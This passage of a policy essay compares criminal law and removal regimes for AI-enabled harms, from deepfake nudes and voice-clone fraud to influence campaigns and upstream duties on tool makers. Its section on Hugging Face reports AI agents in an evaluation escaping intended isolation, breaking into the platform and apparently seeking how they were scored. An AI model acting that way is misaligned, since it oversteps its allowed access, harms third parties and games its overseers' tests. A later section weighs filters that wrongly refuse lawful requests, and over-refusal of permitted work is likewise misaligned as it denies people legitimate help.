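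American courts have been sceptical of such laws. Besides the Hawaii ruling, a federal judge in August 2025 struck down a California law that required large platforms to block deceptive election deepfakes, because federal law shields platforms from liability for what users post. The EU's main new tool is labelling. Since 2 December 2026, providers of older generative AI systems have also had to mark their output as AI-generated in machine-readable form or face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). Platforms could use these marks to warn viewers without deleting anything, but a determined faker could use an open model that adds no mark.

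Influence campaigns fit the two regimes less well. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian campaigns, as The Record reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The Iranian operators used seven fake journalist identities and placed nearly 100 articles, counting republished ones, in about a dozen outlets. The deception was about who wrote the articles, so a regulator or moderator reading one after a complaint would see only an opinion piece.

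Criminal law covers some of this conduct. Britain's foreign interference offence, for example, carries up to 14 years in prison. But the people responsible often work for a government that won't extradite them. OpenAI could act because it saw what its users were doing across many accounts. A campaign that ran an open model on its own computers would leave no such records with any AI company.

### Why removal cannot undo a payment, an intrusion or an infection

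In February 2025, fraudsters cloned the voice of Italy's defence minister and asked business leaders for money, supposedly to free kidnapped journalists. One business leader, Massimo Moratti, sent nearly €1 million. A takedown order would not have helped, because there was no public recording to remove and removing one would not have brought back the money. Italian police instead traced the payment to a Dutch bank account and froze it.

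The bank is better placed to help with this kind of fraud than the phone company or the maker of the voice tool. Since October 2024, British banks have generally had to reimburse people whom fraudsters trick into sending a payment within the UK, up to £85,000. The rule gives banks a reason to delay suspicious transfers, whether or not the caller used AI.

Computer intrusions have the same problem. Once an attacker has copied a hospital's records, the hospital can fix the security flaw but can't take back the information. Removal can still help if the attacker later publishes the records, because a host then has something to take down, but it reduces only the harm from publication and not the harm from the intrusion itself.

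Biological attacks are the extreme case. No AI-assisted release of a pathogen appears to be publicly known. If one happened, the pathogen could spread from person to person, and a takedown deadline for websites would not affect that spread. Removing dangerous instructions before an attack makes more sense, but it is still much less effective than removing images. Harm from a fake nude builds up with each viewer, so removal after 100 views can still prevent most of it. With instructions for a weapon, one capable reader could be enough, and that person may have been among the first 100. American law provides for life imprisonment for developing a biological weapon, but that may not deter someone who expects to die in the attack.

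### The break-in at Hugging Face

Both regimes also assume that a person did something. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was running a cybersecurity evaluation and had meant to keep them isolated. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 agents had joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how OpenAI scored the evaluation.

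A removal regime would have had nothing to take down in this case, because nobody had posted an image or a video. The victim was a company whose systems the agents had entered. The closest thing to a takedown was switching the agents off, which only OpenAI could do.

In most cases in this field, police lack a suspect or evidence. In the Hugging Face attack, everyone soon knew that OpenAI had run the agents, and the company's records could show much of what they had done. But criminal intent may be missing. Hacking offences usually require someone to gain access intentionally without permission, and nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI meant the agents to attack Hugging Face. A court can't imprison an agent, and people at the company may have been careless without committing a hacking offence.

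California filed a civil lawsuit against OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). The state can argue this without proving that anyone intended the break-in. If it wins, other developers will have a reason to spend more on containing their agents. However, a lawsuit comes after the damage, and the company's duty becomes clear only when a court rules. Legislators could set that duty in advance.

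### Duties on the makers of nudify tools

The EU now has a ban that applies to those who make or supply nudify tools. It took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026; official text in Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The ban covers AI systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. It also covers systems that generate child abuse material.

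A provider breaks the rule by offering a system in the EU if either of these is true:

- The system's intended purpose is to make such material.
- The system can foreseeably and repeatedly make it without significant technical changes, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards against this.

The first test covers the site that made Joanne's picture, and the second could cover a general image generator such as Grok. The second test is similar to California's allegations against OpenAI, since both depend on what the developer should have foreseen and what it did about it. The preamble to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) suggests safeguards such as training a model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

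The ban doesn't cover partly nude pictures that don't reveal intimate parts, so a system could still depict a real woman in a bikini. The ban on using such systems may also not apply to the former member of Joanne's club, because the AI Act generally exempts purely personal use. His conduct would have to be handled under national criminal law. However, the consent exception avoids one of the main objections to Minnesota's law, because a service designed to make intimate images can stay on the market if it reliably collects and can demonstrate the consent of the person shown.

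In Britain, section 99 of the Crime and Policing Act, *Purported intimate image generators*, makes it a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a nudify tool. Hanson and Levitt (2026), in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, explain that the test is whether a reasonable person would consider that the tool was made or supplied to create fake intimate images. A developer therefore can't escape liability by calling a nudify app a "photo editor". The maximum sentence is three years, six times the maximum for making a single fake, according to McKnight (2026), a partner at a criminal defence firm. McKnight expected the offence to start on 29 June 2026, but some parts of the Act are still not in force.

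The offence applies to companies as well as individuals. Some general chatbots are a separate problem because they fall outside the Online Safety Act. Osborne Clarke notes that ministers can now extend the Act's duties to AI services, but they would first have to make regulations.

### Which suppliers a duty could cover

Banning the tool itself is only one option. Ding and colleagues used more than a hundred sources to map the technologies behind sexual deepfakes, which they sorted into 11 categories with five roles.

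| Role | Technologies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | Training datasets, AI models, apps and sites that run them | Almost 35,000 "deepfake" model variants on developer platforms |
| Distribution | Social networks, chat groups, dedicated sites | Fakes of 26 members of the US Congress on 11 sites |
| Discovery | Deepfake communities, search engines, advertising platforms, app stores | 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress women or put them in a bikini |
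| Infrastructure | Developer platforms, hosts and other critical services | Amazon or Cloudflare served 62 of 85 nudify sites |
| Payment | Card companies, payment firms, cryptocurrency | A nudify market worth an estimated $36 million |

The removal laws in earlier sections mostly concern the distribution row, along with search engines. Ding and colleagues reviewed 63 US state laws and found that only five explicitly targeted companies or others responsible for the technology. Two of the five cover platforms and websites that carry the images, so only three concern the tools that make them.

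Even those three differ. Tennessee's law depends on what a tool was designed to do, while Arkansas lets its attorney general sue over a tool that someone has used to make a deepfake, if the provider lacked reasonable safeguards. So a nudify app that nobody has used might be illegal in Tennessee but not in Arkansas.

The infrastructure row looks promising because a few large companies served 73% of the nudify sites in that audit, and those companies have offices and lawyers that regulators can contact and reputations to protect. A duty to drop such customers could affect dozens of sites at once, including offshore ones. Shultz and colleagues recommend due-diligence duties for hosts, domain registrars, app stores and payment firms. They also want search engines to remove every result for a site once authorities have seized it, which would take little effort and would clear the leftover results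 they found.

The map shows which companies are involved, but not how much abuse would stop if one of them withdrew its services. The nudify sites could find other hosts, as users found other forums after MrDeepFakes closed. The apps had more than 705 million app store downloads between them, but that total doesn't measure abuse, because many people will have installed a general photo editor for ordinary reasons. Ding and colleagues call for research on how a measure against one technology affects the rest.

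### The objections to upstream duties

Open-weight models are the biggest obstacle, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards and the developer can't recall the copies people have saved. When Civitai banned models made to depict real people in 2025, users copied more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

The EU's lawmakers partly recognised this, because the preamble allows a system's release strategy to be considered when deciding which corrective measures are reasonable. But it is unclear how much a developer who has released an open model must do. If someone else adds a small file that teaches the model to undress people, a regulator might call this a significant technical modification, which would help the original developer. The regulator would then do better to pursue the person who published the file, but that person may be anonymous. Shultz and colleagues want the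 ban to cover the misuse of open-weight models, along with the gateway pages they found in their audit.

Still, duties can raise the effort involved. Many people who would upload a colleague's photograph to a website won't install a model and learn to run it. The scarcity after Civitai's ban suggests losing an easy source has an effect for a while, even when copies survive elsewhere.

General-purpose tools raise a different problem, because a filter that stops abuse also stops some lawful requests. Suppose an image editor handles 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are abusive. A filter that blocks 95% of the abusive requests and wrongly refuses 1% of the others would stop 950 fakes and refuse about 100,000 lawful requests, or about 105 for every fake it stops. On a nudify site, where nearly every request is abusive, a total ban would block almost no lawful requests.

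Most wrongful refusals would be minor. Someone who can't edit a beach photograph can use other software, but the victim of a fake nude can't undo it. Many people would accept 105 failed edits to prevent one fake nude. Refusals are more serious for artists, sex educators and doctors, who may find that every large provider refuses the same work. The EU's preamble protects medical uses and clothing try-on apps, but a cautious company may refuse some of these anyway, because wrongly allowing a prohibited image could cost it up to 7% of its turnover.

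Companies also don't yet know what "reasonable and adequate" means. The European Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, more than a month after the ban took effect, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Victims' advocates have the opposite worry. In Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear*, the digital rights advocate Belén Luna Sanz argues that requiring an identifiable person sets a much higher threshold for protecting victims. The ban has applied for only a few days, so it is too early to know who is right.

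For cyberattacks and biological weapons, upstream duties may be the only option that takes effect before the harm occurs. Some AI companies already limit what the public can ask about dangerous biology and give vetted researchers fuller access, which reduces the burden on lawful users. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. This is weaker than a ban because a company can publish a poor plan and follow it. The open-weight objection is also more serious here. Someone who removes the safeguards from a downloaded model and makes a fake nude harms mostly one victim, but a single biological attack could kill thousands.

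### The best use of each regime as a template

Criminal law is the better template when people can be prosecuted before the worst harm happens. Police in Britain who find a child abuse image generator on a laptop can act before the owner shares a picture. Laws against developing biological weapons and preparing a fraud or cyberattack work the same way. For irreversible harms, these early offences are more useful than long sentences for the completed crime. They also carry the greatest risk of punishing harmless people, such as a security researcher who keeps attack software to test a company's defences, so they need clear exceptions for legitimate work.

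Removal suits public items that can harm more people the longer they stay up. Apart from child abuse material, the strongest candidate may be the scam advert that uses a deepfake of a real person to sell a fake investment. The advert is identifiable, the platform that took payment for it is easy to find, and the person whose face it uses can report it and confirm at once that the endorsement is false. Removing the advert after 48 hours would not help people who had already paid, but it would protect those who would otherwise have seen it later.
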